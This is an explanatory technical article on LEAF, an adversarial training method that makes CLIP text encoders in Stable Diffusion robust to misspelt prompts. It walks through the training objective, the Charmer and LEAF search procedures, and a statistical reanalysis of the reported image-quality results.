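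The most similar earlier method, TeCoA, trained the image encoder to classify altered pictures correctly by comparing each picture with the text embeddings of the category names in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Schlarmann and colleagues found that this training protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's categories and can distort everything else. They also found a fault in its use of cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, so the lengths can change arbitrarily during training. Models built on CLIP often use the vectors at their full length, so these changes can ruin their output.

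FARE needs no categories, and its squared distance penalises changes in length as well as direction. In tests with LLaVA, FARE scored higher than TeCoA on both clean and altered pictures when both encoders were trained at the smaller limit. On clean pictures, the average score across four captioning and question-answering tests was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA. When an attacker altered the pictures within that limit, the scores fell to about 2, 33 and 28.

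The length of the token states also matters in an image generator, but a loss based only on cosine similarity does not measure it. Doubling every token state would leave all cosine similarities between them unchanged, but it would double the values in the cross-attention layers and make the attention weights much more extreme.

Keeping the distance small also keeps the cosine similarities nearly intact. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound that amounts to the following, where $u$ is the original embedding of an input, $v$ is the new one and $w$ is any embedding that they are compared with:

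$$\bigl|\cos(u,w)-\cos(v,w)\bigr|\ \le\ \frac{2\,\lVert u-v\rVert}{\max(\lVert u\rVert,\lVert v\rVert)} .$$

They state the inequality for images compared with texts, but it holds for any three non-zero vectors, so it also applies to a retrained text encoder. If the new embedding moves by 1% of its length, no similarity score can change by more than 0.02.

### The objective for text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues replace the picture with a caption and the pixel limit with an edit budget. Write $f_0$ for the original text encoder and $f_\theta$ for the one in training. The objective, which they call TextFARE, is

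$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\substack{d_{\text{Lev}}(S_i,S_i')\le k\\ S_i'\in\mathcal{C}(S_i)}}\ \lVert f_0(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{C}(S_i)$ contains either all texts or only those that satisfy the semantic constraint.

The formula in their preprint has a second sum in place of the maximum. This is evidently a misprint, because the accompanying text describes a min-max problem, the appendix refers to the "inner max", and the algorithm keeps only the edit with the highest loss. Using the sum would produce a different encoder, because training would minimize the total loss over all permitted edits, and a dozen edits with very high loss among 12,000 harmless ones would have little influence on the result.

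TextFARE trains the new encoder to give an altered caption the same vector $f_0(S_i)$ that the frozen original encoder gives the clean caption. For example, the target for "griezly bear" is the original encoder's vector for "grizzly bear". Because the UNet was trained on the original encoder's vectors, this target makes the two encoders interchangeable. A simpler objective, which only required the new encoder to give the clean and altered captions the same vector, would not ensure this. An encoder could satisfy it perfectly by giving every text the same vector, which would make the encoder useless. Even without this collapse, it could rotate all its vectors by the same amount, which would preserve the similarities between texts but make the vectors unusable for the UNet.

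The encoders that Abad Rocamora and colleagues released load as ordinary CLIP text models and use the original tokeniser. The tokeniser therefore still splits a misspelt word into the same odd pieces, but training has changed how the encoder's layers process them.

This reasoning applies only to the pooled embedding. Training acts almost directly on the token state at the end-of-text marker through that embedding, but the loss has no term for the other token states. Training could therefore shift the vectors for "A big burly" without penalty, as long as the end-of-text state stayed correct. Large shifts are unlikely, because training starts from the original weights, changes them in small steps and uses the same layers for every position.

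TextFARE also has no separate term for clean captions. A clean caption has zero edits, so it falls within the edit budget and its loss can never exceed the worst-case loss. If training brought the worst-case loss down to zero, the new encoder would agree with the old one on every clean training caption. In practice the worst-case loss stays well above zero, so clean embeddings can still move. *LORE* (2025), a later method for image encoders, adds an explicit limit on how far clean embeddings may move during training.

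### Charmer, the slower search

Projected gradient descent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it doesn't work on characters because a "g" can't become slightly more like a "k". The program has to try substituting whole characters instead.

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced Charmer, the search method that produced the worst-case edits in the image tests. They designed it to make language models misclassify texts. On news articles from the AG-News collection, it changed the language model BERT's classification in 98.5% of cases, with 3.7 edits on average. The best earlier method they tested succeeded in 90.0% of cases and needed 6.3 edits.

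Charmer treats a text as a row of slots, one for each character and one for each gap before, between and after the characters. A text of $|S|$ characters has $2|S|+1$ slots, so "Hello" has 11. Changing the content of one slot can make any of three edits. Filling a gap inserts a character, overwriting a character replaces it, and emptying a character's slot deletes it.

The search has two stages. Charmer first puts a space into every slot in turn, or removes the space if the slot already holds one, and records how much each change raises the loss. It then takes the $n$ slots with the highest losses, tries every character of the alphabet in each, and keeps the text with the highest loss. For a second edit, it repeats both stages on the result. The first stage rests on the assumption that where a space does harm, other characters will too.

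The bear caption has 125 slots. With 95 possible characters and $n=20$, a version called Charmer-20, finding one edit takes 125 encoder evaluations for the slots and 1,900 for the characters. That is about a sixth of what an exhaustive search needs, but still a lot for one update on one caption. The number of slot evaluations also grows with the length of the text, and the longest AG-News text, at 844 characters, has 1,689 slots. Because captions of different lengths need different numbers of evaluations, they are awkward to process together.

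### The LEAF search

LEAF keeps the two stages but samples at random in both, with a fixed number of trials $\rho$:

1. Choose $\rho$ slots at random in the caption.
2. Put a space into each of them separately, which gives $\rho$ altered captions.
3. Run these captions through the encoder and keep the slot where the space moved the embedding farthest from the target.
4. Choose $\rho$ characters at random and put each of them into that slot.
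5. Run the new captions through the encoder and keep the most damaging one.
6. Repeat from the first step until the caption has had $k$ edits.

If the semantic constraint applies, every altered caption must pass the word count check before the encoder evaluates it. The program replaces any caption that fails with the original.

To follow the bear caption through the search, take $\rho=6$ and suppose that the random draw gives these slots:

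| Slot | Text with a space in the slot | Word check |
|---|---|---|
| "g" of "grizzly" | burly rizzly bear | passes |
| "g" of "grass" | with rass in | passes |
| "b" of "background" | the ackground. | passes |
| gap in the middle of "background" | the back ground. | fails, one word more |
| gap before the full stop | the background . | fails, same number of words |
| space between "bear" and "is" | no change | fails, same number of words |

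The encoder evaluates the three captions that passed and three copies of the clean one. Suppose that "rizzly" moves the embedding farthest. The program then draws six characters for the first slot of "grizzly", say "!", "k", "7", "d", "?" and "W". The word check rejects "drizzly" because it is an English word and would change the caption's meaning. Of the other five, the search keeps the one that moves the embedding farthest. This could plausibly be "!rizzly", because Charmer found that misspelling of this caption in the image tests.

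With $k=1$, the search ends here, and the training step adjusts the weights to move the vector of "A big burly !rizzly bear" closer to the clean caption's original vector. With $k=2$, the search would draw new slots in the caption that already contains "!rizzly". Neither LEAF nor Charmer revises an earlier edit, so both can miss a pair of edits that do damage only in combination.

LEAF needs $2\rho$ evaluations per edit for a caption of any length. With $\rho=50$, that is 100 evaluations for the bear caption, compared with 2,025 for Charmer-20. Because the number is the same for every caption, the program can process a batch of 128 captions in two passes of 6,400 texts each.

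One such search will usually miss the worst edit. Fifty random draws, some of them repeats, cover about 41 of the 125 slots in the bear caption and about 39 of the 95 characters. But each caption is used 30 times, with new draws each time, so the encoder is trained on many different misspellings of "grizzly". Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared LEAF's search with an exhaustive search of all single edits on 100 AG-News texts, and the gap in loss narrowed as $\rho$ increased.

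### Edits that the search passes over

LEAF draws its characters from an alphabet that doesn't include a deletion symbol. As printed, the algorithm therefore trains only on insertions and replacements, not on words with a missing letter, such as "grizly".

As printed, LEAF's algorithm also almost never trains the encoder on edits that replace the space between two words, such as "stopssign" for "stop sign". When Charmer tests a slot that already holds a space, it removes the space. LEAF replaces it with another space, as in the last row of the example, so the caption stays the same and the slot is almost never chosen.

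The attacked captions that Abad Rocamora and colleagues print fit this explanation. For SD-1.5, they list ten MS-COCO captions with the two most damaging edits that Charmer found for each encoder. One of the 20 edits against the original encoder replaces a space, compared with 11 of the 20 against the LEAF encoder, which produce strings such as "Avwomanastands" and "Aqkitchen withra refrigerator". On ten captions from Flickr30k, the counts are one and six. Twenty captions is a small sample, and the pattern could have another cause, since fusing two words damages both with a single edit. But if the gap in the search is the cause, treating spaces as Charmer does would easily close it.

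### Does the faster search train an equally good encoder?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the searches on ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model. They trained its text encoder three times with each search, using a different random seed and one pass through the data each time, and measured how well the trained encoders classified AG-News texts into four topics. CLIP can do this without further training if each topic has a picture to represent it. It assigns each text to the topic whose picture is most similar to the text. Adversarial accuracy is the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly after Charmer-20 makes its most damaging single edit to each one.

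| Search used in training | Evaluations for the bear caption | Seconds per batch of 128 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer-20 | 2,025 | 118.19 | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Charmer-1 | 220 | 15.17 | 76.4% | 60.2% |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 100 | 3.23 | 76.6% | 59.8% |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 40 | 1.83 | 76.9% | 58.3% |

With $\rho=50$, LEAF's adversarial accuracy is 0.4 points below Charmer's, about as much as results vary between seeds. With $\rho=20$, the gap is closer to two points and probably real. Charmer-1, which tries characters in only one slot, trains as good an encoder as Charmer-20 in an eighth of the time. Beyond a certain point, a more thorough search seems not to improve training.

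In the table, LEAF with $\rho=20$ is about eight times as fast as Charmer-1, the fastest version of Charmer. With $\rho=50$, the setting Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose for their final encoders, it is about five times as fast. These figures only roughly support their description of LEAF as an order of magnitude faster than Charmer's fastest version. LEAF is 37 times as fast as Charmer-20. Its time also hardly varies between batches, with a standard deviation of 0.17 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for Charmer-20.

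The full training takes 18,750 batches. At the speeds in the table, the search alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF at $\rho=50$, just over three days with Charmer-1 and nearly 26 days with Charmer-20. It would take longer for the encoders in Stable Diffusion, which are larger than ViT-B/32.

The comparison shows only that the searches train equally good classifiers of news topics, and classifying news is quite different from generating images. It also has no baseline for ViT-B/32 without adversarial training. There is such a baseline for ViT-L/14, the size that SD-1.5 uses, where adversarial accuracy rose from 44.7% with the original text encoder to 60.1% with the LEAF encoder.

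### The training recipe

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared several combinations of settings and chose $k=1$, $\rho=50$ and the semantic constraint for the final encoders. The training texts are the captions of the first 80,000 samples in DataComp-small, a collection of images and texts from the web. Training needs no images because the loss compares only text embeddings.

Each training step processes 128 captions. The frozen encoder computes the target vectors, the search finds one damaging edit for each caption, and the AdamW optimiser changes the weights to reduce the distance. The learning rate, which scales the size of these changes, rises gradually to $10^{-5}$ over the first 1,400 steps and then declines. After 30 passes through the data, the encoder has trained on 2.4 million altered captions, and the search has evaluated 240 million.

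The training runs on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained four sizes of encoder this way: ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14, ViT-g/14 and ViT-bigG/14. They trained each encoder separately. SDXL uses two of them, ViT-L/14 and ViT-bigG/14, so these two were never trained together on the same misspelling, although the attack in the image tests targets both at once.

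### How far training lowers the loss

The most direct check is to measure the training loss on texts the encoder was not trained on. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this on AG-News, using Charmer-20 to search for the most damaging single edit before and after training. The clean column gives the squared distance between the new and original embeddings of the unaltered text, which is zero before training by definition.

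| Encoder | Constrained edits, before → after | Any edits, before → after | Clean text, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 58.4 → 23.6 | 82.6 → 41.7 | 6.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.4 → 40.7 | 111.3 → 76.3 | 13.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 112.3 → 66.0 | 175.0 → 121.6 | 18.8 |

For ViT-L/14, the worst-case loss fell by 60% under the semantic constraint and by half without it. The second result is more informative because training never included edits that create new words. On 100 texts, the robust encoder also had a lower loss than the original encoder when the program tried every possible single edit. The limited search used in training was therefore enough to protect against a complete search, at least for single edits.

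The losses are squared distances, so they exaggerate the improvement. Their square roots give the typical distance that a constrained worst-case edit moves an embedding, which falls from about 7.6 to 4.9, or by a little more than a third. Misspelt texts therefore end up considerably closer to their targets but still do not match them. Training also moves the embeddings of clean texts by about 2.6, a third of the distance that the worst edit used to cause, which puts them slightly away from where the UNet expects them.

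Adversarial training works much better on images than on text by this measure. With ViT-L/14 and the smaller pixel limit, FARE reduced the image encoder's worst-case loss by a factor of 14, from 789.7 to 56.4, whereas LEAF reduced the text encoder's by a factor of 2.5. Pixel changes and spelling changes are hard to compare, however, and the image loss started far higher. One difference may be that an altered image still resembles the original pixel by pixel, while an altered word reaches the encoder as different tokens.

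The larger text encoders improve less. Under the semantic constraint, the loss falls by 45% for ViT-H/14 and 41% for ViT-g/14, and their clean embeddings move farther. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the losses are higher because larger models have longer vectors, but longer vectors wouldn't explain a smaller percentage reduction. All sizes were trained on the same 80,000 captions with the same settings, and the larger ones may simply need more training. The comparison doesn't include ViT-bigG/14.

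## Does the robust encoder reduce topic drift?

Stable Diffusion probably shows the wrong subject less often for edited captions when the LEAF encoder replaces the original one. When a search program makes the two most damaging edits it can find in each MS-COCO caption, the match between image and caption falls about a third less with LEAF than with the original encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not count the images that show the wrong subject, so the size of the reduction in topic drift has to be estimated from averages and a few examples.

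### The image experiment

Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the ViT-L/14 text encoder in SD-1.5, and both text encoders in SDXL, with their LEAF versions and changed nothing else in either generator. The prompts were captions from MS-COCO and from the first 5,000 images of Flickr30k. The MS-COCO averages also seem to cover 5,000 images, because the percentages of images that SD-1.5's content filter flagged are all multiples of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000.

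Charmer-20 searched for the worst-case edits to each caption under the semantic constraint. For SDXL, it minimised the embedding similarity averaged over the two encoders. The scores come from the separate ViT-B/16 model.

The search ran separately against each encoder. Reusing the edits that worked against the original encoder would have made LEAF look more robust than it is, because an attacker who knows about LEAF can search for its particular weak points. But with separate searches, the two encoders mostly received different misspellings. In the kitchen caption, the search produced "kit>chen" and "withmcabinets" against SD-1.5's original encoder, and "Aqkitchen" and "withra refrigerator" against LEAF. A difference in scores therefore reflects both how well each encoder handles a given misspelling and which misspellings the search found.

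In the ten MS-COCO captions printed for SD-1.5, the edits changed the word for the main subject in six captions with the original encoder and in six with LEAF. These examples therefore don't suggest that the search against LEAF edited less important words. Running both sets of perturbed captions through both encoders would show how much of the improvement remains when the misspellings are the same.

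### Scores after one to four edits

The table gives the average text-to-image CLIPScore on MS-COCO. SafeCLIP is a version of the ViT-L/14 encoder that its developers retrained to keep sexual and other unsuitable content out of images, rather than to handle misspellings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested SafeCLIP only in SD-1.5.

| Edits | SD-1.5, original | SD-1.5, SafeCLIP | SD-1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
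|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.43 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 23.75 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 20.41 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 17.94 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

LEAF has the highest score in every row for both generators. The differences are too large to be due to chance. For example, at two edits in SD-1.5, LEAF scores 2.27 points higher than the original encoder, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.1 points because each average covers 5,000 images.

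A fairer measure of protection is how far each model's score drops from its own score on clean captions. In SD-1.5, the clean score is 31.50 with the original encoder and 31.00 with LEAF. At two edits, the score drops by 8.54 points with the original encoder and by 5.77 with LEAF, which is 32% less. In SDXL, the clean scores are 31.90 and 31.80, and LEAF reduces the drop at two edits from 7.25 to 4.66 points, or by 36%. The benefit is largest at two edits, even though training used only one edit per caption. At one and at four edits, LEAF reduces the drop by about a quarter in SD-1.5 and by about 30% in SDXL.

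With three character edits, LEAF scores about the same as the original encoder does with two (22.59 against 22.96 in SD-1.5, and 24.69 against 24.65 in SDXL). An attacker therefore needs to change roughly one more character to do the same damage. This is little protection against an attacker who can change any number of characters, but it matters more when the attacker has to keep the prompt looking almost normal.

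Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only worst-case edits in their image experiment, so they did not measure how much LEAF helps people who simply mistype. A robust encoder has less damage to prevent in that case, because random characters hardly lowered the original encoder's scores in the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues.

LEAF's results are somewhat better when the generated images are compared with the original photographs. In SD-1.5, two edits lower the average image-to-image CLIPScore by 16.1 points with the original encoder and by 9.7 with LEAF. In SDXL, the drops are 13.9 and 8.5 points. The drop is about 40% smaller with LEAF in both models.

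### Smaller gains on Flickr30k

On Flickr30k, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only one and two edits. The drops here are smaller from the start, possibly because the captions tend to be longer, so the same number of edits damages a smaller share of the text.

| Edits | SD-1.5, original | SD-1.5, SafeCLIP | SD-1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.72 | 29.32 | 30.37 | 31.24 | 31.63 |
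| 2 | 27.71 | 26.24 | 28.43 | 28.30 | 29.83 |

With two edits to the caption, LEAF reduces the fall from the clean score by 24% in SD-1.5 and 28% in SDXL. With one edit in SD-1.5, however, the original encoder scores 0.35 points higher than LEAF, a gap of more than four standard errors and so too large to be a sampling accident. This is because LEAF starts 0.64 points lower on clean captions and loses only slightly less to the edit (2.26 points against 2.55). LEAF still has the higher image-to-image score in this case, at 67.5 against 66.4.

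Someone who uses SD-1.5 with longer captions and rarely makes more than one mistake has no reason to change encoders based on the text-to-image score. This exception does not apply to SDXL, where LEAF's clean score is almost the same as the original encoder's.

SafeCLIP is a useful check on whether any retraining of the encoder would have helped. It seems to help a little on MS-COCO, where the score falls by 7.21 points at two edits, 16% less than with the original encoder. On Flickr30k the score falls by 5.92 points, slightly more than the original encoder's 5.56. LEAF scores higher than SafeCLIP in every comparison with perturbed captions, so its advantage is unlikely to come from retraining in general. However, the two encoders' training differs in too many ways to isolate the effect of the misspellings.

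### How many images lose their subject?

The remark that LEAF's images drift less in topic refers only to a set of sample images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also write that the original encoders produce images unrelated to the caption more often than theirs do, but they give no frequencies. In the abstract of the conference version, they make the more modest claim that their encoders can improve generation quality under adversarial noise.

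The closest thing to a count of topic drift comes from five SDXL images, made from the first five MS-COCO captions with two edits to each. With the original encoder, the images for a woman standing in a dining area and a stop sign mounted upside down didn't match their captions at all. With LEAF, all five images resembled the original photographs, apart from errors such as the wrong number of teddy bears. The encoders therefore differed on two captions, and if neither encoder were better, both differences would still favour LEAF one time in four by chance.

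The examples are more credible because Abad Rocamora and colleagues took the first captions in each collection rather than picking the most flattering ones. They printed ten captions from each collection for each generator, which makes 40 comparisons between LEAF and the original encoder. But they don't give totals for their null, partial and total matches or describe how they decided between them.

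The averages contain some further information, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues also report how widely individual scores vary. Suppose that each image either keeps its subject and its full score, or loses its subject and a fixed number of points $D$. If a share $p$ of the images lose their subject, then

$$\text{average fall}=pD,\qquad \text{standard deviation}\ \ge\ D\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The average score in SD-1.5 falls by 14.1 at four edits, and an average fall can't exceed the largest individual one, so $D$ must be at least 14.1. If $D$ is 14.1, the original encoder's average fall of 8.54 at two edits would mean that 61% of the images had lost their subject, and the scores would have a standard deviation of at least 6.9 points. The actual standard deviation is 5.8. For LEAF, the calculation also gives at least 6.9, but the actual figure is 4.4. A larger $D$ makes both mismatches worse.

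Many images must therefore lose only part of their score, which contradicts the all-or-nothing account. Perhaps the bear is there but the grass is missing, or the picture has become harder to recognise. LEAF's scores are even farther from the all-or-nothing pattern than the original encoder's.

Topic drift should be concentrated among the lowest scores, and LEAF reduces their number by more than the averages suggest. On clean captions, a score of 20 is about four standard deviations below SD-1.5's average, so hardly any normal image should fall below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the averages and standard deviations give these estimates for the share of MS-COCO images below 20:

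| Generator and edits | Original encoder | LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| SD-1.5, 2 edits | 30% | 12% |
| SDXL, 2 edits | 19% | 5% |
| SD-1.5, 4 edits | 68% | 48% |
| SDXL, 4 edits | 57% | 33% |

These percentages are calculated from summary statistics, not counted, and the real scores may not follow the bell curve they assume. The limit of 20 is also arbitrary, and moving it to 22 changes the first row to 43% and 23%. But LEAF raises the average score and narrows the spread, so a large reduction in very poor matches at two edits is likely under most reasonable assumptions. At four edits the reduction is proportionally much smaller, and a large share of images would still be very poor matches with either encoder.

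SD-1.5's filter for unsuitable content counts individual images, though it detects a rare kind of failure. MS-COCO captions describe everyday scenes, so a flagged image has usually either gone badly wrong or been flagged by mistake. With the original encoder, the filter flagged 32 of 5,000 images on clean captions and 108 at two edits. With LEAF, it flagged 23 and 31. The increase at two edits was therefore 76 images with the original encoder and eight with LEAF. At four edits, the increases were 103 and 49.

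Abad Rocamora and colleagues were surprised that LEAF triggered the filter less often than SafeCLIP, which is meant to prevent such images. LEAF had fewer flagged images at two edits (31 against 54) and at four (72 against 78), but SafeCLIP did slightly better at one and three. This doesn't show that LEAF is a good safety measure. The captions asked for nothing unsuitable, so LEAF could reduce the number of flagged images just by keeping the picture close to a harmless caption. The comparison didn't test how LEAF handles a correctly spelled request for a sexual image.

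### Would CLIPScore notice a missing subject?

Published comparisons differ on how well CLIP scores match human judgement. *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation* (Bent, 2024) cites earlier work in which CLIPScore correlated highly with people's judgements of how well captions fit images. Koo (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between CLIP scores and human judgements when ranking text-to-image models on the Parti-Prompt Arena. HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences, reached 0.83 on the same task.

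Koo's result is about rankings of whole models, which can depend on composition, finish or small details, so it is weak evidence about missing subjects. It gives more reason for caution about small differences, such as the 0.43 points between LEAF and the original encoder with one edit to the prompt in SD-1.5 on MS-COCO. A difference of that size could come from style changes that no user would call an error.

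Directly counting the images that lose their subject wouldn't require a large sample. If 40% did with the original encoder and 20% with LEAF, about 80 captions per encoder would usually be enough to detect the difference. The raters should not know which encoder produced each image.

### Why do the embeddings recover more than the images?

LEAF stabilises the pooled embedding far more than one would expect from the image scores. The table shows the average cosine similarity (×100) between the pooled embeddings of clean and perturbed MS-COCO captions in SD-1.5.

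| Edits | Original | SafeCLIP | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.85 | 71.62 | 86.58 |
| 2 | 33.18 | 50.87 | 73.15 |
| 3 | 20.38 | 35.93 | 60.00 |
| 4 | 12.83 | 26.05 | 49.35 |

With two edits, the robust encoder more than doubles similarity, from 33.18 to 73.15, but recovers 2.27 of the 8.54 points of image score lost with the original encoder. Part of this contrast comes from measuring similarity as a cosine. The angle between the two vectors falls from 71 degrees (a cosine of 0.33) to 43 degrees (0.73), a reduction of about 40%, which is much closer to the recovery of about 27% in image score.

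The scale doesn't explain everything, though. After three edits, LEAF's embeddings are still more similar to the clean ones (60.0) than the original encoder's are after one edit (55.9). If the same similarity had the same effect on the image in both cases, LEAF's images should score at least as well, but they score 22.6, compared with 27.5 for the original encoder. With SDXL, LEAF after three edits and the original encoders after one have nearly the same similarity (64.6 and 67.7), but LEAF's image score is again lower, by 3.6 points.

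SafeCLIP is an even clearer example. On Flickr30k at two edits, it raises the embedding similarity from 42.4 to 59.8, but its image score falls farther than the original encoder's. A stable pooled embedding is evidently not enough to protect the image, and similarities from different encoders can't be compared directly. The problem isn't limited to misspellings. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *GRAN-TED* that a major obstacle to developing better text encoders is the lack of an efficient evaluation that reliably predicts how well a generator will perform with them.

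The similarity in the table compares LEAF's embedding of the perturbed caption with LEAF's own embedding of the clean caption, but the UNet was trained on the original encoder's output. The two LEAF embeddings could match perfectly and still differ slightly from what the UNet was trained on. This effect is probably small, because LEAF's images from clean captions score only half a point below the original encoder's in SD-1.5 and 0.1 points below in SDXL.

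An encoder can also make the embeddings of a caption and its misspelt version more similar by moving all texts closer together. That would improve the figures in the table without making "grizzly" easier to tell from other words. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained encoders without the semantic constraint, the embeddings of ten ImageNet category names moved closer together as the training attacks became stronger. The encoders in the image experiment were trained with the constraint, which may largely prevent this crowding.

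Another of their experiments suggests that the final encoders haven't lost much information about wording. They tried to reconstruct 100 MS-COCO captions from the pooled embeddings alone, by searching for a text with a matching embedding. The reconstructed texts contained 34.4% of the captions' words with the original ViT-L/14 encoder and 46.4% with the robust encoder. If the embeddings of different captions had become nearly identical, recovering the words should have become harder. Measuring the average similarity between unrelated captions under each encoder would test this more directly and provide a baseline for the figures in the table.

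### Does training protect the vectors that the image network reads?

The most promising explanation for the gap is that LEAF trains the pooled embedding, while the UNet mainly uses the token states. The paper's notation, in which the encoder turns each text into a single vector, suggests that the loss covers only the pooled embedding. The loading code that Abad Rocamora and colleagues released doesn't contain the training loss, so it can't be used to check this.

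If that reading is right, CLIP's structure determines which token states the training can influence. In the last layer, the end-of-text position collects information from the next-to-last layer's word vectors, and the result becomes the pooled embedding. An error in the next-to-last layer's vector for "bear" can therefore increase the loss. The last layer also computes a new vector for "bear", but this vector doesn't affect the pooled embedding, so training changes it only indirectly.

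The padding tokens after the end-of-text marker are even less protected, because they come too late in the sequence to affect the pooled embedding in any layer. These tokens make up most of a short prompt's token states.

SD-1.5 uses the last layer's output, where the loss covers only the vector at the end-of-text position. SDXL uses the next-to-last layer's output, where errors in the word vectors can affect the loss, and also receives one pooled embedding directly. However, any repair that training makes only in the last layer does not reach SDXL's cross-attention.

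If poorly protected token states were an important cause, LEAF should help SDXL more than SD-1.5, and on MS-COCO it does. It reduces the fall in score by 32% in SDXL and 23% in SD-1.5 at one edit, and by 36% and 32% at two. This evidence is weak because the two generators differ in many other ways, including the number and size of their text encoders. But it counts against the idea that SDXL loses most of the protection by reading an earlier layer.

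Image retrieval offers another comparison because it uses only the pooled embedding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used CLIP to find the MS-COCO photograph that belonged to each of 1,000 captions. With the original ViT-L/14 model, the right photograph ranked first for 49.1% of clean captions and 30.7% of captions with two edits. With the robust model, it ranked first for 48.7% and 40.2%. The robust model thus reduced the loss from 18.5 to 8.5 percentage points, or by 54%, compared with a 32% reduction for the image scores in SD-1.5.

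One would expect this if training protects the pooled embedding better than the token states. However, the two experiments aren't closely matched. In the retrieval test, the search pushed each caption towards an unrelated sentence, such as one about a pyramid, and the robust model also had a retrained image encoder. Small errors also affect a percentage of correct answers differently than they affect an average similarity.

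Measuring the token states directly would be more convincing, and the released encoders make this possible. Comparing the states row by row won't work, because a misspelt word can split into extra tokens, which shift every later row. But the output of the cross-attention layers doesn't depend on the order of the rows, so a researcher could give the UNet the same noisy image with the clean and the perturbed caption, and measure how much that output changes with each encoder.

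The same measurement would help show how much of the remaining damage comes from the encoder and how much from the UNet. If LEAF kept the cross-attention output nearly constant and the subject still disappeared, the cause would be how strongly the UNet reacts to small changes, which is the kind of weakness outside the encoder that Gao and colleagues suspected. If the cross-attention output changed a lot, the obvious improvement to try would be training the encoder on the token states as well as the pooled embedding.

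## What does a robust encoder cost on clean prompts?

On correctly spelt MS-COCO captions, the LEAF encoder lowers SD-1.5's average text-to-image CLIPScore from 31.50 to 31.00. In SDXL, the loss is 0.1 points or less and may be due to chance. But both figures are averages over captions of everyday scenes, and the ViT-L/14 encoder loses more on tests where the meaning depends on a single word.

### Scores on clean captions

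Abad Rocamora and colleagues generated images from the unaltered captions with both the original and the robust encoders. The last column of the table shows each loss divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance alone.

| Generator and captions | Compared with | Original | LEAF | Loss | Loss in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-1.5, MS-COCO | caption | 31.50 | 31.00 | 0.50 | 8.6 |
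| SD-1.5, Flickr30k | caption | 33.27 | 32.63 | 0.64 | 10.0 |
| SDXL, MS-COCO | caption | 31.90 | 31.80 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| SDXL, Flickr30k | caption | 33.85 | 33.82 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| SD-1.5, MS-COCO | photograph | 73.31 | 73.06 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| SD-1.5, Flickr30k | photograph | 71.27 | 70.73 | 0.54 | 2.6 |
| SDXL, MS-COCO | photograph | 71.87 | 71.78 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| SDXL, Flickr30k | photograph | 69.07 | 69.06 | 0.01 | under 0.1 |

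The standard errors depend on what the published ± values mean. Abad Rocamora and colleagues print 31.50 ± 2.87, for example, without defining the second number. It can hardly be the uncertainty of the average, because individual scores would then have to vary by about 200 points (2.87 times the square root of 5,000) on a scale that ends at 100. It must be the standard deviation between images. With $n=5{,}000$ images for each encoder and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference is

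$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}.$$

For SD-1.5 on MS-COCO, this gives a standard error of 0.058, so the loss of 0.50 is about 8.6 standard errors, too large to be chance. For SDXL, the standard error is 0.057 and the loss is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

This formula treats the two sets of images as unrelated, which overstates the standard error here. Both encoders received the same captions, and some captions probably score well with any encoder. If $r$ is the correlation between the two scores for the same caption, the numerator shrinks by $2rs_1s_2$. A correlation of 0.2 would bring SDXL's loss on MS-COCO to the threshold, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 2.5 standard errors. The individual scores would show whether the loss passes the threshold, but even if the loss is real, it is only 0.3% of the score.

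LEAF scores lower in all eight rows. Four of the rows use the same images as the other four with a different comparison, so the evidence is weaker than eight separate results would be, but it is still more consistent with a small real loss than with chance. With SD-1.5, the measured loss is larger on Flickr30k than on MS-COCO, but the two losses differ by only 1.6 standard errors.

It is unclear why SDXL loses less, given that both of its text encoders were retrained. One possible reason is that changes to the encoders' last layer don't reach SDXL's cross-attention. Replacing one encoder at a time would show where the small loss comes from.

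### How much does half a point matter?

The scores of individual SD-1.5 images vary by about 2.9 points, so a half-point difference is too small to notice in a single image. If the scores follow a bell curve, an image made with LEAF would score lower than one made with the original encoder about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the encoders were equally good.

The average loss of half a point seems to consist of many small changes rather than a new source of topic drift. If losing the subject lowers an image's score by 14 points, for example, the same average loss could arise if one clean caption in 28 now produced the wrong subject, but the standard deviations make this very unlikely. Failures at that rate would have raised the standard deviation on MS-COCO from 2.87 to about 3.9, and even a 1% failure rate would have raised it to about 3.2, assuming that failures were no more common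 among high-scoring images than among others. It actually rose to 2.94, and on Flickr30k it fell slightly.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often prompts contain damaging edits. Let $C$ be the loss on a clean prompt, $G$ the gain on a perturbed one and $q$ the share of perturbed prompts. LEAF breaks even on average score when

$$q=\frac{C}{C+G}.$$

| Generator and captions | Break-even share, 1 edit | Break-even share, 2 edits |
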